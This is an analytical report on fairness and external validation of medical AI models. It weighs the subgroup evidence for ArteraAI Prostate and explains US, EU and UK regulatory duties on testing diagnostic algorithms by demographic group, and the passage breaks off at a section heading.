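Products on the market can be easier to examine than research models, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for some devices. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, found only four FDA-authorised AI tools for cancer slides, one of which reads cell samples instead of tissue. They found at least nine in Europe, but cite criticism that European approvals reveal too little about how developers trained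 and tested their products.

The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025. It predicts whether a man's prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body (metastasis) or kill him within ten years. Artera also sells a laboratory test, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which combines images of biopsy slides with clinical data, as Artera's *Journal of Clinical Oncology Publishes Significant Evidence in Advancing Racial Equity* explains.

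The authorised software bases its prediction only on the slides. According to the FDA, a laboratory can enter clinical details, but these appear in the printed report and do not affect the prediction. The software is therefore not multimodal, and evidence about Artera's multimodal models does not automatically apply to it.

*Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the original multimodal models. The researchers used 16,204 slides from 5,654 men in five radiotherapy trials. They trained a network to recognise patterns in small patches of tissue without using patient outcomes, and it summarised each man's slides as 128 numbers. In a method called early fusion, they joined these numbers to six clinical variables, including age and blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and gave the result to a set of decision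 trees.

Esteva and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The models predicted metastasis within five years with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the standard risk groups that doctors use. Those risk groups are a weak comparison because they have only three levels. Adding clinical variables to the slides improved on slides alone, but this comparison did not include a model fitted to the clinical variables alone, so we can't tell from it how much the slides add to the best use of the clinical data.

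### African American men in the trials

Roach, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' performance by race in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model* (2025), using data from 5,708 men in five trials, 948 of them African American. They published an earlier version, *Prostate cancer risk in African American men*, in 2022. Both report hazard ratios, which show how much the rate of an outcome rises as the model's score rises. A ratio of 1 would mean the score carries no information about the outcome. In the 2022 version, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the score.

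| Analysis and outcome | African American men | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, metastasis | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2025, metastasis | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.3) | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
| 2025, death after metastasis | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) |

The 2025 paper concludes that the algorithm performed well across racial groups "without evidence of algorithmic bias". The score was informative for both groups, but in every row it was less informative for African American men. A rough test of the difference in the 2025 results gives a p-value of about 0.04 for metastasis and 0.10 for death, though rounding in the published ratios could change either value considerably. The results therefore provide some evidence of a gap, but it is weak.

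The men were also not independent of the training data. The 2022 analysis used the same five trials as Esteva and colleagues and included 932 African American and 4,503 White men, the same numbers as the original dataset. Since 80% of that dataset was used for training, about four in five of these men were probably in the training set. The 2025 analysis has only 54 more men than the original dataset, so it very likely includes most of the same men.

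A model usually performs better on the patients it was trained on. If the training data included both groups, this can hide a gap between them that would appear in new patients. Restricting the analysis to the held-out fifth would have avoided this problem but left only about 186 African American men. About 5% of African American men in the trials had a metastasis within five years, so the analysis would have included around nine such cases.

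Roach told Sava (2025), in *AI Predicts Prostate Cancer Prognosis Fairly Across Races*, that the team considered the algorithm fair because it did not rate one racial group's prognosis as better or worse. This criterion is close to demographic parity, which a model can satisfy while predicting less accurately for one group. Similar average scores were appropriate in these trials because metastasis within five years was about equally common in both groups. Roach also argued that trial data are especially suitable for studying race because everyone receives the same standard of care. That helps separate biology from unequal treatment, but it makes the trials a poor guide to how the model performs in hospitals where treatment is unequal.

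Artera had a large role in this research. An Artera employee was first author on the 2022 paper on the original models, the company helped to fund the 2022 analysis by race, and its staff co-wrote both analyses. Artera announced the 2025 paper as a validation study, but it largely reuses the training patients, so it is not an external validation.

### What the FDA summary shows

The test behind the FDA authorisation was better designed in one important way, because it used 886 men from three American sites, separate from the trials and other studies that supplied the training data. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* reproduces the full FDA summary. The software places each man in one of three risk categories, and the estimated risk of metastasis within ten years was 28.1% in the high category, 6.6% in the intermediate and 3.3% in the low.

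Only 72 of the men were African American. These are the estimated ten-year risks by race, with 95% intervals.

| Category | African American: men / metastases | African American: risk | Other: men / metastases | Other: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 / 2 | 35.6% (1.6 to 77.2) | 134 / 28 | 27.4% (18.6 to 36.9) |
| Intermediate | 26 / 2 | 8.7% (1.4 to 24.8) | 188 / 10 | 6.3% (3.2 to 10.8) |
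| Low | 36 / 2 | 9.0% (1.3 to 26.3) | 492 / 11 | 2.9% (1.5 to 5.2) |

African American men in the low-risk category had a slightly higher estimated risk than those in the intermediate category, and three times the estimated risk of other men in the low-risk category. The estimate for this group is based on two men, and the interval ranges from less than half the risk of other low-risk men to nine times that risk. If the threefold difference were accurate, a "low risk" result could persuade some African American men to delay treatment they needed.

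The FDA nevertheless describes the categories as validated in both groups, while warning doctors that the number of African American patients was limited. The warning deserves more weight than the word "validated", because the study had only 36 low-risk African American men. Estimating a 9% risk to within 3 percentage points would take about 350, all followed for the full ten years.

The summary also gives results by treatment, but not by age or site. Without results by site, a reader can't tell whether accuracy was similar at all three or poor at one.

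In a separate test, three laboratories repeatedly scanned slides from the same 52 samples on the same type of scanner. The category never changed for 45 samples but sometimes did for the other seven. In one case, two laboratories always got "intermediate" while the third always got "low". Most of the seven were close to a boundary between categories, so some disagreement was likely. The disagreement is still a clear example of measurement shift, since the tissue was the same each time.

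### A test in native African men

In March 2026, Webking, Trivedi and colleagues, in *An artificial intelligence–digital pathology algorithm to predict outcomes*, reported the first test in native African men of an Artera model that combines pathology slides with clinical variables. They had outcomes for 88 men. Almost all had radiotherapy, and half were followed for 27 months or less.

For each increase of one standard deviation in the score, the rate of metastasis was 2.68 times as high (95% interval 1.14 to 6.32), and the rate of cancer recurrence detected by blood tests was 4.38 times as high (1.87 to 10.27). The C-index was 0.86 for metastasis and 0.84 for recurrence.

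These men came from a population outside the American trials, so this is much closer to an external validation than the analyses by Roach and colleagues. It is encouraging that the score had any predictive value with different laboratories and fewer resources. However, the width of the intervals suggests that only about five to ten men had each outcome. The metastasis result is compatible with a hazard ratio as low as that for African American men in the trials, or several times higher.

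The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the model works equally well in African and other men. Its follow-up was too short to reveal much about ten-year risk. Like the earlier research, it had co-authors from Artera.

### How many ill patients a subgroup needs

A simple formula shows why results like these are so uncertain. If a model has a sensitivity of s among n ill patients, the 95% margin of error is roughly

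1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

| Ill patients in the group | Margin for a sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points |

The margin of error for a group's result depends on how many ill patients the group has, not on the size of the study. A test set of 10,000 people may include only 20 ill patients from a small group. Adding patients to the other groups barely helps. If one group has 20 ill patients and another has 200, the margin of error for the difference between them is still 18 percentage points.

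Studies with small samples can therefore miss real gaps between groups. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in the larger of these groups and 70% in the smaller. A standard significance test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Researchers would need about 290 ill patients in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

Small samples can also make a model appear to perform unequally across groups when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of five groups, and each group has 20 ill patients. Chance alone would put the best and worst groups about 21 percentage points apart on average. With 200 ill patients per group, the average difference would still be about 7 points. A gap between the best and worst groups is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also show how large a gap they would expect if the model performed equally well in every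 group.

Combining groups, as RadFusion did with race, gives more precise results but can hide the problem being studied. Pooling patients from several hospitals is usually better, as long as the researchers also check for differences between the hospitals.

### Matching outside patients to the target population

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026) proposes scoring how closely each patient in an external dataset resembles the patients used to develop the model. The scores are meant to separate the model's own faults from the effect of a different patient mix.

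The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The developer trains it on patients from the development data who were not used to train the prediction model. The autoencoder makes larger errors when rebuilding the data of patients unlike those it was trained on, so the size of the error shows how unusual a patient is. The developer can share the autoencoder with other hospitals, which can then score their own patients without seeing anyone else's records.

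How researchers use the scores depends on where the hospital plans to use the model. If the model is for the original population, they give more weight to outside patients who resemble that population. If it still performs badly, it may have a fault that the first test missed. If the model is for the new hospital, researchers include every patient there and compare results for those who resemble the original population and those who don't.

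Suppose a new hospital has 100 ill patients, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. The model detects 85% of ill patients who resemble the patients in its development data and 60% of those who do not, whatever their group.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 patients | 24 patients | 77.5% |
| Group B | 4 patients | 16 patients | 65% |
| Everyone | 60 patients | 40 patients | 75% |

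An ordinary external test would show a sensitivity of 75%, and splitting the results by group would also show a gap of 12.5 points. The matched analysis shows that the model does worse on group B because more patients in that group are unlike those in the development data. That suggests collecting more training data from such patients, in both groups, instead of setting a separate threshold for group B.

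The researchers tested the method on Dutch registry data, using models that predict death after a heart valve procedure. In some cases, a model that seemed poor overall worked as well as expected for patients similar to those in its training data. In others, a model with acceptable overall results performed poorly for part of the population.

The method has some limits for multimodal models. It was applied to tables of clinical data, and measuring how unusual a scan is would be harder. Someone also has to choose the cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar patients. Dividing patients by familiarity as well makes small groups even smaller. In the example, only four ill patients in group B count as familiar, far too few to confirm that the model works equally well for them.

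### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines can make the limits of a small study visible. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe their patients, how they developed and tested the model, and how it performed, including in important subgroups. The STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets are that creators document which groups are missing or poorly represented, and that users check whether those limits affect how well a model works for different groups.

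The most useful addition to the ArteraAI research would be a table giving the numbers of men and of metastases in each racial group, separately for training and test patients. The FDA summary gives these counts for its test patients, so readers can see how little evidence supports the results for African American men.

Feng argues that multimodal studies should also fit a separate model for each data source and test them all on the same patients. This takes little extra work in a study that already has the data. Feng suggests that journals ask authors to state what level of evidence they reached when they claim a model is clinically useful. Journals would also allow claims of improved care only in studies that measured care or outcomes. None of the 177 studies tested a model prospectively, so the 15 that claimed improved care would have had to drop the claim under that rule.

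## What do US authorities expect?

No federal rule sets a minimum accuracy that a medical AI model must reach in each demographic group. Companies that sell models, hospitals that use them and vendors that build them into health record software have different duties. Much of what US authorities expect is only advice. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Who it applies to | Legal force | Status |
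|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation of medical devices | Companies that sell device software | Binding | In force |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | The same companies | Advice | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | The same companies | Advice, though an authorised plan limits later changes | Current version from August 2025 |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | Hospitals and others that receive federal health money | Binding | In force |
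| Transparency rules for decision support | Vendors of certified health record software | Condition of a voluntary certificate | Ending around the new year |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals | Voluntary | Published September 2025 |

### Routes to market

Software that diagnoses disease from a medical image is a medical device under federal law, and a company normally needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The FDA has three main routes to authorisation.

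| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo classification | The device is new and its risk is low to moderate | Rules for that type of device can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective, usually on the evidence of clinical studies |

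*FDA guidance on AI in medical devices*, a page from an industry vendor, reports that about 96–97% of AI authorisations went through the 510(k) pathway and that their clinical evidence is often limited. A company can often meet the 510(k) standard by testing its software on stored scans with known diagnoses, without having to show that patients do better.

Equivalence to an earlier device is also a weak test of fairness. Suppose the earlier device detects 88% of ill patients in every group. The new one detects 90% in group A, which includes nine-tenths of the ill patients, and 70% in group B. Its overall sensitivity is also 88%, so the two devices look equivalent unless someone compares their results by group.

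The De Novo route can produce firmer requirements, because the FDA writes "special controls" for each new type of device, and later products of that type must meet them too. *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (Priority Review, 2026) lists two recent examples: software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, and software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The FDA first classified both in December 2023 and wrote the controls into federal regulations three years later. The controls for the camera software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

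Some special controls already require a kind of subgroup testing. The regulation for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose suspected lesions (21 CFR 892.2090) requires enough test cases from "important cohorts" to estimate the software's performance in each one and the uncertainty of that estimate. Its examples are cohorts defined by clinical factors, other diseases and how the image was taken. It doesn't list race, sex or age, so a company and its FDA reviewer have some freedom to decide which groups are important.

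### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on testing is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft it issued on 7 January 2025. The draft covers what companies should include in an application by any of these routes.

According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the FDA recommends testing a device on data from different sites than those that supplied the training data. This is external validation in the narrow sense, and it would help to detect a model that had learned to recognise a hospital's X-ray markers. According to the same summary, companies should not clean the test data. By that standard, a study that removed poor-quality scans before testing, as RadFusion did, would give too favourable a picture of performance in routine use.

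Companies should also write a statistical plan in advance that covers subgroup analysis. Otherwise, a company with results for 20 subgroups could publish only the five most flattering. The appropriate subgroups depend on the device. For a multimodal model, they could reasonably include demographic groups and patients who lack one of the data types.

A company that tests at several outside sites still needs separate results for each one. Pooling the sites could inflate the reported performance, as happened when Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

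The FDA's draft guidance encourages labelling that clearly explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*. The draft also includes an example model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. A hospital would learn most from a card that gave the number of ill patients in each group beside the sensitivity, as the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate partly does.

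The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. The agency had planned to publish the draft by September 2024 but missed that date, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA had received 48 submissions when comments closed in April 2025. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that some commenters objected to covering every kind of AI instead of only the more advanced kinds. Others wanted stronger testing for demographic fairness, according to BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

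The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027. It seems the FDA had not published it by early December.

Even a final version would not bind companies, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not law. But a company that ignores the advice risks a delay, because a reviewer who considers the evidence for a device insufficient can ask for more or refuse authorisation.

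Vision–language models may eventually have their own guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new duties.

### Change control plans and retraining at a hospital

A company normally needs a new FDA submission if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI because retraining on data from new patients can alter every prediction. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

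*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the FDA's current advice. According to Knobbe Martens's summary, a plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will assess them. The company specifies the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update. It also assesses the risks. If a later change stays within the plan, the company can make it without another submission.

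A plan can cover updates that are the same for every customer or that differ between hospitals. For example, a company could state that it will recalibrate its model at each site using data from 1,000 local patients, and use the new version only if calibration improves in a separate local sample.

Full retraining at a hospital needs stricter conditions, because the model could improve on average while getting worse for a small group. Suppose the plan allows an update only if sensitivity falls by no more than 5 percentage points in any racial group. If the old and new versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of ill patients, the company would need about 310 ill patients from each group for an 80% chance of showing that the update meets this condition. Few hospitals could supply that many, so the company would probably have to keep a shared test set from many sites.

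The plan belongs to the company, so it does not cover changes a hospital makes when it fine-tunes a purchased model by itself. That hospital may take on responsibilities that normally fall on the manufacturer. The rules for models that hospitals build for their own use are less settled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

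### Software that escapes FDA review

Some decision-support software is not a medical device at all. Under a law Congress passed in 2016, software is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a device such as an ECG machine.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
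- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, age and sex is easy to fit into the exemption because any doctor can check the calculation. A neural network that weighs 5,000 entries in a patient's record is much harder to fit because the doctor can't see how it produced its output. Software meant for patients to use doesn't qualify.

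The FDA slightly relaxed its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance favoured software that offered a list of options.

The exemption treats multimodal models unevenly. A tool that uses only laboratory values, diagnoses and race may avoid FDA review if its reasoning is open to inspection. Adding an X-ray to the same tool makes it a device. Yet in both versions, data from the patient record could be the main source of a gap between patient groups.

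### The duty on hospitals under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024), including nearly every hospital.

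Section 1557's definition of a patient care decision support tool includes algorithms, software in medical devices, flowcharts, formulas and calculators, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. A tool can therefore be exempt from FDA review and still fall under Section 1557. Tools for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding don't count, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

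The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. It also sets two more specific duties, which CustomsMobile reproduces. A hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

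The rule doesn't specify which tests or sample sizes count as a reasonable effort, and HHS confirmed in a letter to providers that it does not prescribe which steps they must take. When it issued the rule, HHS said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed, whether the hospital used the tool as intended and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large university hospital that never asked a vendor about performance by race would be in a weaker position than a small rural clinic that asked and received no answer.

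Hospitals had to comply with these duties by 1 May 2025. That spring, the American College of Radiology warned that changing policy priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made enforcement harder to predict.

The 2024 rule's duties on decision support tools are still law. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that dealt with gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice (2026). The list does not include the provision on decision support tools, and HHS confirmed in the notice that the rest of the rule remains in force.

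A separate change may weaken the duties as they apply to race. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally, under its rules for Title VI, the 1964 civil rights provision on race, colour and national origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Most of the gaps that researchers find in medical AI are unequal effects, with no sign that anyone intended them. LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that an unintended racial gap no longer breaks either law. The Section 1557 rule still requires reasonable efforts, and it is uncertain how a court would reconcile that duty with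 the Title VI change. The bans on age and sex discrimination come from other statutes, so this argument should matter less for age gaps, which are the largest in most imaging studies.

### The end of the health record labels

To make those efforts, a hospital has to know what a tool uses and how well it works. Until now, federal rules for health record software have helped hospitals find this out. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies such software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, according to the National Law Review.

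Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they cover who built and funded the tool, its intended population, known risks, training data, validation and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they also cover the use of demographic data as inputs. The list also includes measures of accuracy and fairness on outside data, if the developer has them.

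ONC is now withdrawing this requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, removes the attributes and vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the original proposal would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, and ONC justified dropping these AI labels by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected saving from the whole rule at $1.55 billion.

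ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. It takes effect on 27 December, except for some parts that start on 1 January 2027. The old requirement is therefore still in force in early December, though vendors have little reason to write new labels now.

ONC may be right that few doctors read the labels, since a busy doctor is unlikely to look through 31 items before responding to a sepsis alert. But the labels are better suited to the staff who choose and check software. They showed these staff whether a tool uses race, sex or age, which Section 1557 requires hospitals to ask. Without the labels, hospitals still have that duty but no longer have a standard way to find out.

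### Voluntary guidance on local testing

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to set up a process for governing AI, ask vendors how they tested for bias, check that a tool suits the hospital's patients and monitor it once it is in use. They also encourage confidential reporting of safety problems. A hospital doesn't have to follow the guidance to keep its accreditation.

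This advice covers the local testing that no federal rule specifically requires. Its main weakness is that small hospitals may have neither the data nor the statisticians to follow it. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. It also includes a checklist to use before buying a tool, criteria for keeping race as an input, and sample contract clauses. As the federal labels disappear, a contract may be the most reliable way to get the same information, though large hospital chains can insist on such clauses more easily than rural hospitals can.

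### One product, several testers

Suppose a company wants to sell software that estimates the probability of a pulmonary embolism from a CT scan, D-dimer and other laboratory results, and the patient's race. The software is a device because it analyses a scan. The company could use the 510(k) route if a similar device exists, but combining the scan with blood results and race might raise new safety questions and lead to the De Novo route.

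The company has to test the complete product well enough to satisfy the FDA. If it follows the draft guidance, it will test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data and plan its subgroup analyses in advance. It would be sensible to include patients with no D-dimer result and patients whose race is missing or wrong in the record, and to test a version without race, since the arguments for including race depend on whether it improves predictions for each group. But the FDA authorises the product as a whole, so the company doesn't generally have to show that every input improves performance.

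The hospital must recognise that the tool uses race and make reasonable efforts to reduce any risk of discrimination. It could ask for the company's results by race and compare them with its own. A record vendor that supplies the tool as part of certified software must also provide the source attributes until the requirement ends, but the vendor has no such duty if the hospital buys the tool separately.

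If the company removed race from the inputs, race would no longer trigger the specific duties under Section 1557, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The network might still recognise race from the CT scan, and DLA Piper points out that the rule did not directly address this kind of hidden bias. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs could therefore overlook a model that treats patients differently by race.

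Local data would rarely be enough to answer the question. If the hospital scanned 1,000 patients a year for suspected embolism, 18% had one, as in INSPECT's test set, and a tenth of its patients were Black, it would see 18 Black patients with an embolism each year. Reaching the 200 or so needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity would take 11 years. Fifteen similar hospitals could collect the same evidence in nine months. No US rule requires hospitals to pool their results, and the company, which sells to all of them, is better placed to organise the pooling.

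### Should subgroup testing be compulsory?

The case for a stricter duty is that the present rules let each party assume that another has done the test. The FDA can authorise a device with very few patients from a minority group, and a hospital can meet its duty without measuring anything. Companies also gain little from looking for a gap that might put off buyers. If all companies had to test, one that tested thoroughly and published a poor result would no longer be at a disadvantage.

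The number of scans a company needs depends heavily on how it collects them. Suppose it needs 200 patients with an embolism from each of four groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of patients. If it takes scans as they come, it needs about 22,000. If it selects patients by group from stored records, it needs about 4,400, though it must then reweight the results to calculate overall accuracy. Stored scans make this feasible for common conditions, but there may not be enough patients with a rare cancer and ten years of follow-up.

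Business groups worry mainly about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could hold back useful tools, discourage investment and benefit foreign competitors. The comments concern generative AI, but the argument applies to other devices too. Delay can also harm the patients a fairness rule is meant to protect. If RadFusion's gains are real, for example, keeping such a product off the market while researchers studied the small remaining race gap would harm patients of every race more than the gap does.

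A rule that set a maximum gap of, say, 5 percentage points would also block many fair products, because test results vary by chance. If a model truly detects 85% of ill patients in each of two groups, and is tested on 200 ill patients from one and 50 from the other, the measured gap would exceed 5 points in over a third of such tests. Companies might respond to the limit by levelling down.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to report. Regulators could require companies to publish the number of ill patients tested in each group, the sensitivity and specificity, and the margin of error, and to keep collecting data after authorisation for groups with too few ill patients. This would delay few products and would not force companies to equalise results across groups. It would also give hospitals most of the information they need to meet their duty under Section 1557.

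## What do the EU, the UK and other regulators expect?

The European Union comes closer than the United States to a binding duty to look for gaps between demographic groups, but that duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Britain and Canada rely mostly on general device law, supplemented by advice. No law in the EU, Britain or Canada explicitly requires a company to test its model at a hospital that supplied no training data.

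### Two EU laws for one model

The embolism software from the end of the previous section combines a CT scan, blood results and the patient's race. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 already covers it as a device, and the AI Act of 2024 will add AI-specific duties.

The MDR sorts devices into classes by how much harm they could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices.

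The AI Act builds on this system by classing an AI medical device as "high-risk" if it needs a notified body's assessment, so most diagnostic models will be high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, the notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the company will not need two separate approvals.

Combining data types can make it unclear which EU device law covers a model. Tests on blood, tissue or DNA samples come under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) rather than the MDR. If a model uses both data from such tests and other data, EU guidance on medical software, first issued in 2019, assigns it to one law according to which source mainly drives its result. The embolism software would probably stay under the MDR because its result depends mostly on the scan. A model that combines a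 mammogram with a polygenic risk score is harder to classify.

The amended AI Act also lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. It has separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video, but none for models that combine them. To assess a model that uses scans, laboratory values and clinical notes, a body would presumably need three of these codes. It could hold all three and still not examine the fusion step, where a model can give an unreliable input too much weight.

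### What the two laws ask for

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) does not mention artificial intelligence. A company must define the patients its device is for and support its claims with suitable clinical evidence. Its technical file should normally include the results of software tests performed "both in-house and in a simulated or actual user environment". Once the device is on sale, the company must keep collecting data on its performance. The MDR does not explicitly require results by sex, age or ethnicity, but a notified body can ask for them.

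The AI Act is more specific. These are its main duties on fairness and generalisation.

| Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Use training and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and suited to the people and places the model is for |
| Bias | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
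| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions for use |
| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings |
| Results by group | Record accuracy for specific groups in the technical file and, where appropriate, describe it in the instructions |

The requirement in the last row is the closest EU law comes to compulsory subgroup testing. It does not list the groups or set a minimum accuracy, a maximum gap between groups or a minimum sample size, so a company could meet its wording with a figure based on very few patients.

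A representative test set can still contain too few patients from a minority to measure a model's sensitivity for them. Suppose a test set of 2,000 patients matches the population exactly, 10% have the disease and 3% belong to an ethnic minority. The test set then contains six ill patients from that minority, and a sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. To measure sensitivity properly, the company would have to include more of these patients than their share of the population. The EU AI Act allows this, because in addition to representative data it requires data with "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups concerned.

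The AI Act's term "validation data" can mislead medical readers. It means data for tuning a model during development, and the final check uses "testing data". A company that reports validation results in the act's sense has not necessarily validated its model in the medical sense.

### Is a test at an outside hospital compulsory?

Neither law explicitly requires external validation. Both require evidence suited to the intended patients, and the AI Act also requires the data to take account of the geographical and clinical setting. A model trained and tested on data that reflect that setting is presumed to meet this particular requirement. A company could therefore take its training and test patients from the same ten hospitals if it could show that those hospitals represent its market.

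A model can be much less accurate outside the hospitals that supplied its training data, as Zech and colleagues found with their pneumonia model. A company that wants to sell across the EU would find it hard to argue that patients from one city represent patients everywhere in the EU, so in practice a notified body may well expect data from other places.

The EU's wording has some merit because it focuses on the intended population. A test at a second hospital proves little if that hospital closely resembles the first, as in the larynx study, where all three centres used the same type of endoscope. But the EU rule leaves each notified body to judge whether a device meets it, and hospitals can't easily see how strict that body was.

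### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing a model by ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as a special category, along with health and genetic data. Companies may process such data only on limited grounds. The AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias, and the July amendments moved it to a new Article 4a. A company that relies on it must meet all these conditions:

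- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- Nobody outside the company receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
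- The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The first condition should be easy to meet for evaluation, because artificial X-rays can help train a model but can't establish how often it misses disease in real patients.

The ban on sharing is a bigger obstacle, because getting enough data on small groups often requires many hospitals. Each hospital could instead count the ill patients its model found and missed in each group and share only the totals, though very small totals might still identify someone. The deletion rule also complicates monitoring, because a company that has corrected a gap and deleted the data needs new data to check the next version.

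Article 4a already applies, so companies can start looking for bias before the main duties begin. The European Union also extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk AI, which would include hospitals, but did not require them to look for bias. The permission does not help where the data don't exist, and many European hospitals do not record ethnicity. Nearly every hospital records age and sex, and neither is a special category of data, so companies have little excuse for not reporting gaps by either.

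### What applies now and what has moved

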